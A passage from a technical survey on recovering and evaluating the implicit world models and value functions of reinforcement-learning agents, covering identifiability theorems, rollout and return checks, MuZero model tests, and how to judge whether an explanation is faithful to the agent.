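Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The goals offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, so the agent's first action showed which was more likely. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

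| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The error falls with goal depth and then levels off, at a lower level for agents with more training. Every agent failed completely on some goals (δ = 1), so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, though their *average* failure rates could still be low. The researchers measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The error was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of that depth, as in the theorem.

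This result is encouraging, but the errors are larger than they look. At least 15 of the 20 possible next states have probability zero after any action. If the average covers all 20, as the description suggests, estimating zero for every transition would give an average error of only 0.05. Agents trained on 3,000 steps or fewer did worse than that at every depth.

The agents were also model-based, meaning that each built a model from its training data and planned with it. The procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent known to have one, but not that it works on an agent trained without one. The error that remains at great depth is probably the error in the agent's own model.

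Checking an agent's competence on the simplified goals is difficult too. If P is 0.7, the chance of 50 successes in a row is about 1 in 56 million, so nobody could measure the failure rate by counting successes. The researchers could calculate it because they knew the environment. The full procedure avoids this problem because the better of its two alternatives always has at least a one-half chance of success. But it requires the agent to understand unwieldy goals. With 50 attempts, "at most 25 arrivals" covers more than 600 trillion different orders of success and failure. Richens and colleagues point to recent agents that accept arbitrary goals in the same logical language, but leave testing the procedure on them to future work.

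### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 0.5. Without this limit, an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin. The alternatives' chances of success add up to 1, so it would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing about the transition model. The extended theorem's error bound is also looser, at 0.11 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0.

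Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two sequences, like those in the experiment, are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster for deep goals than in the original theorem.

The requirement that δ hold for every goal is the least realistic, as the experiment showed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces it with a limit on the average failure rate, and allows randomising agents. The resulting bound on the average error has one part that shrinks with depth and another, proportional to the average failure rate, that does not. This makes sense, because an agent can have a low average failure rate and still fail every goal that involves a few particular transitions, and deeper goals cannot reveal what it never learned about those transitions.

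Lu and colleagues respond to the same problem by certifying one transition at a time. Their goals offer a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. For a certified transition, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With n = 100, they report a guarantee of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the general bound of Richens and colleagues. (The latter had also derived a 1/n rate, but only for agents with a very low failure rate and deep goals.)

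The analyst must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition qualifies for the certificate. The method can therefore be used to audit the agent but not to discover the dynamics. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when the task was to fetch a pen and write on paper, with both objects on uncertified transitions.

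### Environments the agent cannot fully see

Richens and colleagues left open whether the transition model can be recovered in partly observable environments, and the two later answers seem to contradict each other. Cifuentes proves that it can be recovered, even from an agent to which all states look the same. Nayebi argues that it cannot be recovered in general, because different hidden dynamics can produce identical behaviour.

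The difference is in how they state the goals. Cifuentes defines goals by the true states, including those the agent cannot recognise. With no time limit, an agent can achieve such a goal by wandering at random, and it may never notice that it has succeeded. Its only informed decision is the first one, between the two alternatives, and it must know the probability to choose well. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals were defined by observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying dynamics.

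Goals about observations are more natural for a robot with a camera, and Nayebi proves a weaker result for that case. If two histories require clearly different predictions, and the agent does well on goals that test those predictions, then its memory must differ between the two histories, but this doesn't provide a transition model.

### A model that the agent may never use

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to compute the transition probabilities, but not that the agent computes them. An analyst could recover the 0.7 in the same way from an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal, although nothing in the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The Sokoban studies provide the kind of evidence missing here, because the researchers changed the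 network's internal plan and saw its behaviour change.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents trained for one reward function, such as the Crafter and Atari agents in earlier sections. The policy of such an agent holds only part of the information about the environment, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) quantifies how much.

Nayebi shows that even a perfectly recovered transition model doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. If *left* and *right* each lead to A half the time, we can't tell from the model whether *right* would also have led to A on an occasion when *left* did.

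An agent's past behaviour does not always predict what it will do after the environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects patients' blood pressure and recovery. The system then has to treat some patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. The researchers construct two internal models that agree on everything the system has seen but differ on these patients. In one model, the first treatment succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. In the other, the first succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. The system's past behaviour fits both models, so an observer cannot tell from it which treatment the system will choose.

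### Recovering dynamics that the actor wrongly believes in

So far, we have used a competent agent to measure the environment's real dynamics. The same procedure can also recover the dynamics that the agent *believes* in.

For this, Richens and colleagues measure success by the agent's own model M:

P_M(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P_M(the best policy achieves the goal).

Here the failure rate covers only planning faults, such as a search that stops too early, because M may be arbitrarily wrong about the world. The proof and the error bound stay the same.

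The unreliable *left* action shows how much the choice of model matters. Suppose the agent switches from *back* to *forward* at k = 3 instead of k = 7. The procedure then returns 0.3. If the agent is competent by its own model, it believes that *left* leads to A about 30 per cent of the time. But in the real environment, the chance of arriving in A at most 3 times out of 10 is only 1 per cent. By the original definition, the agent therefore has a failure rate of about 0.99, and we can infer almost nothing about the real probability from its choice.

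*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that also recovers a transition model, but from recorded behaviour, without special goals. It was meant to help people who control machines badly because they misjudge how the machines respond. The method assumes that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so better actions are more common but mistakes occur. The Q-values must satisfy the Bellman equation, but with the transition model the person believes in instead of the real one.

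The algorithm fits the Q-values and the believed transition model together, maximising the probability of the recorded actions while penalising differences between the two sides of the Bellman equation. P-learning uses the same equation but starts from known Q-values, which this algorithm also has to infer from the actions.

One task is not enough to identify a person's transition model, because if they are steering towards a single target, a model in which every action they took leads straight to it would explain their behaviour. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with known rewards and look for one transition model that explains the behaviour in all of them. They also try restricting the search to models in which the person is wrong only about which action has which effect. In simulations with artificial users, whose beliefs the researchers knew, the recovered models were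 accurate and improved with more tasks. The restriction helped when the false beliefs were similar to the real dynamics.

They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander with nine landing sites, each counted as a task. The recovered physics had a slower game speed than the real game. The researchers used the recovered physics to build an assistant that worked out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would come closest to this in the real game. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

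These results show that the recovered model is useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players believed in it. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help anyone with slow reactions. The algorithm might infer the same model from a player who understood the physics perfectly but pressed the keys too late. Reddy and colleagues note that people may also know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version. Comparing the assistant with one based on an arbitrary slow-motion model would help separate these explanations. The method has also been limited to simple beliefs, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks.

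The three approaches need different things from the analyst:

| Approach | What the analyst needs | What the analyst assumes | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theorem of Richens and colleagues | the agent's first action for many chosen goals | the agent is competent in the real environment | the real dynamics |
| Their variant | the same | the agent is competent according to its own model | the agent's beliefs |
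| Reddy and colleagues | recorded actions on several tasks, with the reward for each | the person's beliefs stay fixed, and their actions are nearly optimal given those beliefs | the person's beliefs |

The assumption of competence is hard to check from behaviour, because almost any behaviour can look competent under a suitable transition model. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a different transition model in which the same policy does well on all of them. An analyst who recovers such a model may have found a false belief, or may have wrongly attributed one to an agent that plans badly. Deciding between the two requires evidence beyond the behaviour used to recover the model.

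## Testing a learned model and value function against the real environment

An analyst who can run the environment, or a trusted simulator of it, can compare the agent's predictions with what actually happens instead of assuming that the agent is competent. Four main checks test a world model's accuracy, but not faithfulness. From weakest to strongest, they measure error in single-step predictions, error in longer rollouts, error in predicted return, and the success of plans made inside the model.

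### Single steps

The easiest check is to give the model the state and action from each of a set of recorded transitions it was not trained on, and compare its prediction with the recorded next state. As with the Reacher arm, the score needs a baseline, because a model that predicts "no change" will often look accurate.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, used this baseline to test LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, a simple environment in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. The released model's error was 0.41 times that of predicting no change. When Singh left out a colour adjustment that is missing from the released configuration files, the same model's error rose to 5.1 times the baseline. A bad score may therefore come from the way the analyst runs the model.

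A model that predicts single steps accurately can still make errors over longer rollouts. If it gets each step fully right 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, only about 61 per cent (0.99⁵⁰) of its 50-step rollouts are free of errors.

### Longer rollouts

To measure this, the analyst gives the model a starting state and a list of actions, lets it continue from its own predictions, and plots the error at each horizon, because the shape of the curve matters. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* compares two models of a four-legged robot, both trained on 32-step sequences.

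Both models in this 2026 paper predicted the joint angles to within about 0.03 radians up to step 32, so a test that stopped there would not have shown which was better. In the example shown, the weaker model's predicted pose had collapsed by step 96, while the other model's was still within about 0.08 radians at step 160.

The curve can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that errors shrank with horizon in a task with a spinning object, probably because the object comes to rest and is then easy to predict. In the same tests, the error of a model called MoSim started relatively low but grew exponentially.

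### Where the error falls

Averaging a model's error over the whole state treats every error as equally important. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers in the state matter for this task, and the other six describe distractions such as a colour. They added noise to the true dynamics to create models with known faults. Two of these models had almost the same total error over ten-step rollouts, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of episodes using the model with noise only on the distractions, but in 37 per cent using the model with most of its noise on the numbers that matter.

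Which numbers matter depends on the task. When the colour determined which of two goals was safe, adding noise to the colour lowered a model's score from 97 to 82 per cent.

Counting only the relevant errors ranked the artificially noisy models almost perfectly, but it failed on seven models trained on data. The agent using the one with the smallest relevant error reached the goal in only 4 per cent of episodes. Another model was trained on random movements, which rarely include picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", and values below 0.5 count as not carrying it. Every imagined route therefore ended at a locked door, and the agent never reached the goal. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the error on such decisive events separately.

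A model's average error over recorded actions may also not show whether it predicts the differences between actions correctly. Suppose one action would move a block to position 4 and another would move it to position 6. A model that predicts 7 and 9 has a mean squared error of 9, and one that predicts 6 and 4 has a mean squared error of 4. If the goal is at position 10, an agent using the first model picks the right action, but an agent using the second picks the wrong one.

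To separate the two kinds of error, Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, restore the same starting state and try many action sequences from it. If p_j is the predicted outcome of sequence j, z_j is the real one, and p̄ and z̄ are their averages, then

mean of ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + mean of ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖².

The first term on the right is the error that all the actions share, and the second is the error in their differences. The researchers tested four types of world model, including DreamerV3, on four tasks. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the error in the differences improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

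Shared errors can be harmful. If the goal were at position 7, the model that predicts 7 and 9 would also pick the wrong action. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks.

### Predicted returns and plans

The third check is to run a policy both in the model and in the environment and compare the average returns. This weights each error by its effect on reward, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and the result holds only for the policies tested. The swapped model of the four-state environment gave the right average return for one policy and the wrong one for another, so the test should include policies unlike the agent's own.

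How the agent uses its model also affects the result. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a simulated two-link pendulum, and attributes their small size to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. This is reassuring about the agent, but it provides little evidence about the model's accuracy over long horizons.

The hardest check to pass is usually to plan in the learned model and then act in the real environment, as Letcher and colleagues did with their recovered models. A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to find any error that makes a bad plan look good. Success still has to be compared with a control. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), a planner closed a door in 28 of 30 attempts with a trained model and in 27 of 30 with an untrained one, so success on this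 task was not evidence about the model. In a harder version with snow, which used a different image encoder, the planner succeeded 28 times with the trained model and never with the untrained one.

Failure is also ambiguous, because the planner may be at fault. Singh's own LeWorldModel reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traced this gap to the score that the planner tries to optimise, and concluded that the model needed no change. Singh also compared three trained models and found that those with lower one-step errors did better on nearby goals, but the least accurate model did best on distant ones. The planner's score may explain this unexpected result too.

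Min and colleagues test whether planning errors come from the model's predictions or from the score used to rank plans. They score the same candidate plans twice, once using the predicted outcomes and once using the model's encoding of the real outcomes. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, switching to the real outcomes raised the rank correlation between the planner's score and the true distance to the goal from 0.46 to 0.98, so the problem was in the predictions. On a cube task, the correlation was near zero both times, so the score would not help rank plans even if the predictions were perfect.

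### Comparing values with returns

To test a value function, the analyst puts the agent in a state, runs the policy many times and averages the discounted returns. If the returns from n runs have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√n. Suppose the value function predicts 5.0, and 100 runs average 4.6 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 0.2, so the true value probably lies between 4.2 and 5.0, and the prediction could still be right. Using 400 runs would halve the width of this range.

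Runs used to check a value function must use the policy that the values describe, with the same discount factor and the same amount of exploration. They must also be long enough that the rewards after the cutoff carry little weight. With γ = 0.99, rewards after step 500 still carry about 0.7 per cent of the total weight.

A single run per state is not enough to measure the error in that state, because chance affects the return G:

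E[(V̂ − G)²] = (V̂ − V)² + Var(G),

where V̂ is the critic's estimate and V is the true value. If the agent wins a game from some state half the time and a win is worth 1, the correct estimate is 0.5. Every single return is 0 or 1, so the squared difference is always 0.25, although the critic has made no error.

If the analyst can't revisit the same state, they can group states by the critic's estimates. Among all states that the critic rates at about 0.8, the average return should be about 0.8. This check misses errors that cancel out within a group. States from the same episode share much of their outcome, so the sampling error depends more on the number of episodes than on the number of states.

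### Why a small Bellman residual proves little

It is tempting to avoid all these runs by checking whether the values satisfy the Bellman equation. The difference between its two sides is the Bellman residual, and analysts can estimate it from recorded steps. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why this is a poor substitute. If Δ is the error in a value, the residual is

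ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

Errors that successive states share therefore mostly cancel out, as they probably did when P-learning recovered a good model of Reacher from poor values. For example, if γ is 0.99 and every value is too high by 1, the residual is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 at every step of a task that never ends. If the task ends, the last step has a residual of 1 because no further value follows it, but the average over a 1,000-step episode is still only about 0.011.

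In general, if the residual's average size is 1 over the states the policy visits, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. A small residual therefore doesn't prove that the values are right, although a large one does prove that some are wrong.

Missing data makes the residual an even less reliable measure of value error. Suppose that state X leads to state Y, all rewards are zero, and the recordings include the step from X to Y but no steps from Y. The true value of both states is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that assigns 99 to X and 100 to Y has a residual of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 on the recorded step. Multiplying both values by the same number keeps the residual at zero, so the error can be any size.

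Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots. They compared a method that minimises the residual directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly moves the values towards targets computed from an earlier copy of the network. For a simulated humanoid, the results were as follows, with the value error as a share of the average true value:

| Method | Training data | Mean squared residual | Value error |
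|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the residual | from the policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | from the policy itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Minimise the residual | from a very noisy version of the policy | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | from a very noisy version of the policy | 483.69 | 0.10 |

The least accurate values in the table have the lowest residual. Residuals are more informative for comparing value functions trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data. Among these, the residual and the value error were strongly correlated.

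A low training loss can also mislead. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a MuZero-type model is stochastic, the losses used to train it can be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The loss draws one next state from the model and one from the environment, and squares the difference in value. The correct model has an expected loss of 0.42, because the two values differ 42 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts the worthless state has an expected loss of only 0.3. The paper corrects this by subtracting an estimate of the variance that the model's randomness adds. Deterministic models, such as the original MuZero's, don't have this problem.

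### Checking MuZero's model

He and colleagues applied the return and planning checks to MuZero in a study that they released in 2023 and published in 2024. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Since MuZero's model produces no observations, they compared rewards. For a sequence of h actions, the error is

| Σ γᵏr_k − Σ γᵏu_k |, summed over k from 0 to h − 1,

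where r_k is the real reward at step k and u_k is the reward that the model predicts.

The first test used the easiest case, the policy that had gathered the training data. The errors were close to zero for the first few steps and grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Training used rollouts of the same lengths, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for its own policy at the horizons it was trained on.

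Next, they started from states the agent visits and tried every sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 actions in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern appeared in all three games and seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because the agent's choices became more predictable.

The researchers also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors in evaluating later, better policies. A model that doesn't predict more reward for a better policy gives a planner little help in finding it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

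The planning test measured how much MuZero's search depends on its policy network, which normally steers the search towards promising actions. The researchers ran the search once with the policy network's suggestions and once with all actions treated equally. In both cases, they replaced the value network's estimates at the end of each simulated line of play with random play inside the model, so that the value network could not make up for a bad model.

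| Game | Search without the policy network's suggestions | Search with them |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some extent, but far worse than with the real dynamics | better than the policy network alone |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | fails completely | no better than the policy network alone |

Random play is a harsh test of the model because it produces unlikely sequences, where the model is least accurate. A normal MuZero agent would be less affected by these errors. But the searches with the real dynamics also used random play, so the gap between them and the searches with the learned model in Cart Pole comes from the model.

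In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also measured the model's errors along the action sequences that the search explored. The errors were smaller with the policy network's suggestions than without them. Besides saving time, the suggestions apparently keep the search where the model is reliable. The researchers suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies. They tested only the basic version of MuZero, and versions with additional training losses may have better models.

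### How a wrong model can support good play

In the four-state environment, suppose an agent always goes left from S, and its model wrongly predicts that *right* leads back to S. The model gives *right* a value of 0.81 and *left* a value of 0.9, so the agent still plays perfectly. Its recorded games contain no example of *right*, and its predicted return is exact, so neither reveals the error. Only a test that tries *right* from S will reveal it. The error starts to matter if someone blocks the way to A.

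Training would probably have corrected the opposite error. If the model had predicted that *right* leads straight to G, the agent would have tried it, arrived in B and corrected the prediction. Learning therefore tends to fix a model that is too optimistic about an unfamiliar action, but a model that is too pessimistic can stay wrong indefinitely.

Value equivalence theory has the same gap. Grimm and colleagues' guarantee of optimal planning holds only if the model gives every deterministic policy the correct value, because a policy with the wrong value might be the only optimal one.

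Search can also average out errors. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents with an added decoder that turns hidden states into pictures. The pictures became less accurate with every simulated step, especially in Atari games. In the board game Gomoku, the search explored impossible positions, such as one with a stone placed on an occupied point. In Go, the model's individual value estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averages over many simulated steps were much more accurate. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range.

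This protection has limits. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move, possibly because errors accumulated deep in the search.

Changing the environment can also take an agent off its usual path. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested a DreamerV3 agent that controls a simulated two-legged walker. When they lowered the friction of the ground from 0.5 to 0.1, the agent's reward fell from about 650 to about 200. They then measured how far each step of a rollout departed from continuing at the same speed. This departure changed with friction in the real simulator but stayed flat in the model's rollouts.

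The model may have had too little information, though, because it received only five observations before each rollout. These cover less than one full stride and may not show how slippery the ground is. The result also comes from one type of model and one simulated body, and the measure covers only the body's vertical motion.

### Systems without an exact simulator

Testers cannot restore a warehouse robot or a medical system to an earlier state and try another action, so they usually test the model on a log of past operation that it was not trained on. This test measures how well the model predicts the results of the actions the agent took in the situations it met. Both the actions and the situations change when the policy changes.

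*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured how often a learned model exactly predicted the responses of ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. A model that kept learning alongside the policy predicted 84 to 86 per cent of responses, while a fixed model fell from 81 to 68 per cent as its policy changed. The log used for testing should therefore come from the current policy, and the tests should be repeated after an update.

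Rare events may be missing from a log. If a robot tips over on one ramp crossing in a hundred, a log of 50 crossings has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no fall. It takes about 300 crossings to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. It is often more efficient to stage the important cases, such as a wet ramp or a heavy load, and compare the results with the model's predictions.

Robotics researchers have begun to test video world models on whether they predict which robot policies succeed, and the results vary widely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions, and found a correlation of 0.983. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, and *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports 0.61 for seven policies.

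Correlations can flatter a model, because one that adds ten percentage points to every policy's success rate still has a perfect correlation of 1. This kind of optimism is common. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it tested made tasks look easier than they were on the real robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline model often imagined a completed task after a failed grasp. The line fitted to that model's results predicts a success rate of almost 9 per cent for a policy that never succeeds. (This comparison used a simulator, where the true outcomes are known.)

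A model can predict the overall success rate accurately and still be wrong about individual episodes. The percentages in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* imply that 9 of the 105 real episodes succeeded. The model predicted 10 successes, close to the real total, but only 3 of those 10 episodes succeeded in reality.

Real trials are expensive, so the samples are small. *PlayWorld* ran each policy 20 times on the real robot, which leaves a margin of error of about 22 percentage points for a success rate near 50 per cent. Some tests also give the model the actions recorded in the real session, which makes its task easier than predicting the outcome in advance. For example, if the robot tried a second time to grasp a cup, the second attempt is evidence that the first one failed.

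### Checklist tests

It is possible to find errors in a model without knowing what would really have happened, because some predictions break the rules of the environment. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, turned this idea into a method that they adapted from the testing of language software. They tried it on an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that send troops along two lanes to attack the other's bases. The agent looks two moves ahead with a learned transition model, and its search uses states that people can read, such as the health of each base. The tester writes rules of three types and searches a database of the agent's predictions for violations:

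- *State rules* apply to a single predicted state. For example, there can't be troops of a given type without a building that produces them.
- *Transition rules* compare a state with the one predicted to follow it. For example, the health of a base can never increase.
- *Symmetry rules* compare predictions for mirrored situations. For example, swapping the two lanes in the input should swap them in the prediction.

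The agent won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against other trained agents. The researchers picked a game it lost, in which it had predicted 103,520 transitions over 29 decisions. In 26,540 of these predictions, about a quarter, the enemy's top base gained more than 5 points of health. The agent also predicted troops of one type with no building to produce them 663 times, including 611 times at the last decision before it lost. The researchers suspect that the agent had rarely used these troops and so had learned little about them.

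Seven graduate students who had never seen the game then tried the method. After a half-hour tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. The researchers judged 98 of these correct and another 12 usually true. The other 16 were wrong, so when the agent violates a rule, the mistake may be the tester's. The largest group of valid rules, 61 in all, concerned cause and effect. Several of these exposed cases where the agent estimated a nonzero chance of winning after it had already lost. About two thirds of the valid rules were not adapted from the examples the students had seen.

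The method needs readable states, which rules out MuZero. Adding a decoder like the one Guei and colleagues used might help, but a violation could then come from the decoder. The number of violations also doesn't measure how much harm they do, since many may be in parts of the search that didn't affect the agent's choice. To find out, a tester could correct the faulty predictions, rerun the search and see whether the agent chooses a different action.

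A model can also obey a rule and still be wrong. For example, a model that always predicts "no change" obeys the rule that a base's health can't increase, so a checklist also needs rules about what must change.

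## Judging an explanation when the agent may be wrong

Suppose an analyst recovers a warehouse robot's implicit model, and the model predicts that an open passage is blocked. The robot may have learned something false, or the analyst may have recovered its model incorrectly. More runs in the real warehouse will confirm that the passage is open, but they won't show whether the robot or the analyst is mistaken.

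### Why agreement with the environment is not enough

An analyst who checks only whether an explanation agrees with the environment runs a different risk in each of the four cases:

| Agent | Explanation | Agrees with the environment? | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | faithful | yes | none |
| right | unfaithful | no | retraining a sound agent |
| wrong | faithful | no | rejecting a correct diagnosis |
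| wrong | unfaithful | perhaps | approving a faulty agent, or repairing the wrong fault |

Let W be the real environment, A the agent's model and E the explanation, and let d be a distance between models. The triangle inequality gives

|d(E, W) − d(A, W)| ≤ d(E, A) ≤ d(E, W) + d(A, W).

The analyst wants to know d(E, A), the distance between the explanation and the agent's model, but can measure only d(E, W), the distance between the explanation and the environment. If the explanation matches the environment perfectly, d(E, W) is zero and d(E, A) equals d(A, W), the distance between the agent's model and the environment. Agreement with the environment is therefore evidence that the explanation is faithful to the agent only if the analyst has separate evidence that the agent is right.

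For example, suppose the robot's model covers 100 passages and is wrong about five. Someone could copy the building plan and present it as an explanation of the robot. The copy would agree with the environment on all 100 passages, whereas a faithful explanation would agree on only 95. The copy would also match the robot's model on 95 passages. It contains no information about the robot, but a reader could discover this only by checking it against the robot's model on the five passages the robot gets wrong.

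### Five causes of a mismatch

When a recovered model disagrees with the environment, a false belief is only one possible cause:

| Cause | Example | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The robot learned that a passage is blocked, and nobody has cleared up the error. | The belief predicts specific detours, for every destination beyond the passage. |
| Error of the method | The analyst's probe had too little training data. | The result changes with new data, or the method fails on an agent with known beliefs. |
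| Detail the agent never needed | The recovered model gets the colour of the boxes wrong. | Other starting guesses give other colours and fit the agent equally well. |
| Mismatch of concepts | The analyst looks for distance in metres, but the robot counts turns. | The apparent errors shrink when the analyst switches to the other concept. |
| Model the agent doesn't use | The world model predicts a blocked passage, but the policy drives through it. | Editing the prediction leaves the action unchanged. |

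Several of these can occur together. It makes sense to check first for errors of the method and unneeded details, because the analyst can often do so by repeating the recovery with different data or starting guesses. An unused model is harder to rule out from behaviour, because a policy can encode a model that the agent doesn't plan with, as Richens and colleagues point out.

### Predicting the agent's mistakes

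A false belief should lead to particular mistakes, so an analyst who attributes one to an agent can use it to make predictions that would not follow from the facts. In the four-state environment, the agent learned one value for goal A badly (0.84 instead of 1), so column matching indicated that *left* leads from S to B, as *right* does.

An agent with this belief would be indifferent between the two actions. The real agent values *left* at 0.84 and *right* at 0.81, so it goes left. Someone who saw only its actions could explain the choice as tie-breaking, but the two values differ, so it is wrong to attribute this belief to the agent.

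The analyst might then try a weaker belief, that *left* leads to A 16 per cent of the time and otherwise to B. This fits the value of 0.84 if one takes the agent's values for A and B as given. A stricter test computes all the values from scratch in the attributed model, as if the agent had worked them out from that belief:

| Attributed belief about *left* | Value of *left* for goal A |
|---|---|
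| always leads to B | 0 |
| leads to A 16% of the time, otherwise to B | 0.50 |
| always leads to A (the truth) | 1 |
| The agent's own value | 0.84 |

The first belief gives a value of 0 because A would be impossible to reach from S. The second gives 0.50 because the agent would usually land in B and have to go back and try again. The agent's value is closest to the one that follows from the truth, which suggests that it has learned one value badly rather than formed a false belief about where *left* leads.

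The agent's values for another goal would provide further evidence. A false belief about where an action leads should affect the values for every goal to which the difference matters, while a single badly learned value may not affect the others. If the agent has also learned to reach B, the 16 per cent belief implies a value of about 0.97 for *left* under that goal, while the true dynamics imply 0.81.

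### A recovered model that is better than the agent's values

Computing values from scratch also helps interpret a puzzling result. Letcher and colleagues recovered a very accurate model from the Reacher agent's poor Q-values. Values computed in that model should be close to the true ones, so an agent that derived its values from the model would have much better values than the Reacher agent has.

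The recovered model therefore doesn't explain why the agent's values are so far off. The Q-values contain the information in the model, but nothing shows that the agent uses it, so saying that the agent *believes* the model goes beyond the evidence. Someone predicting where the agent will go wrong should look at its inaccurate Q-values rather than the nearly correct model.

Letcher and colleagues note that Q-learning and P-learning resolve the same inconsistency between a model, a set of values and a reward function. Because P-learning resolves it by changing the model, it can turn an error in the values into an apparent belief about the dynamics, as happened with the value of 0.84. An analyst who assumed that the agent knew the dynamics would instead attribute the inconsistency to the values, and the Bellman equation doesn't determine which explanation is right.

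The models recovered from the two MountainCar agents shared most of their errors, which could come from the recovery method or from the agents themselves. To find out which, an analyst could recover each agent's model twice, using candidate networks with different designs and starting predictions. Errors that change with the candidate network come from the method, while errors that stay the same probably come from the agents. The agents may share false beliefs if, for example, both seldom reached high speeds in training.

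An explanation can also be checked by comparing different methods. If a probe, an analysis of Q-values and a test of behaviour all indicate that the robot expects a blocked passage, they are unlikely to share the same fault. But methods that look different can rest on the same assumption. P-learning and the method of Reddy and colleagues both assume that the actor's values satisfy the Bellman equation, so both could be wrong in the same way about an actor whose values violate it.

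### Agents with known false beliefs

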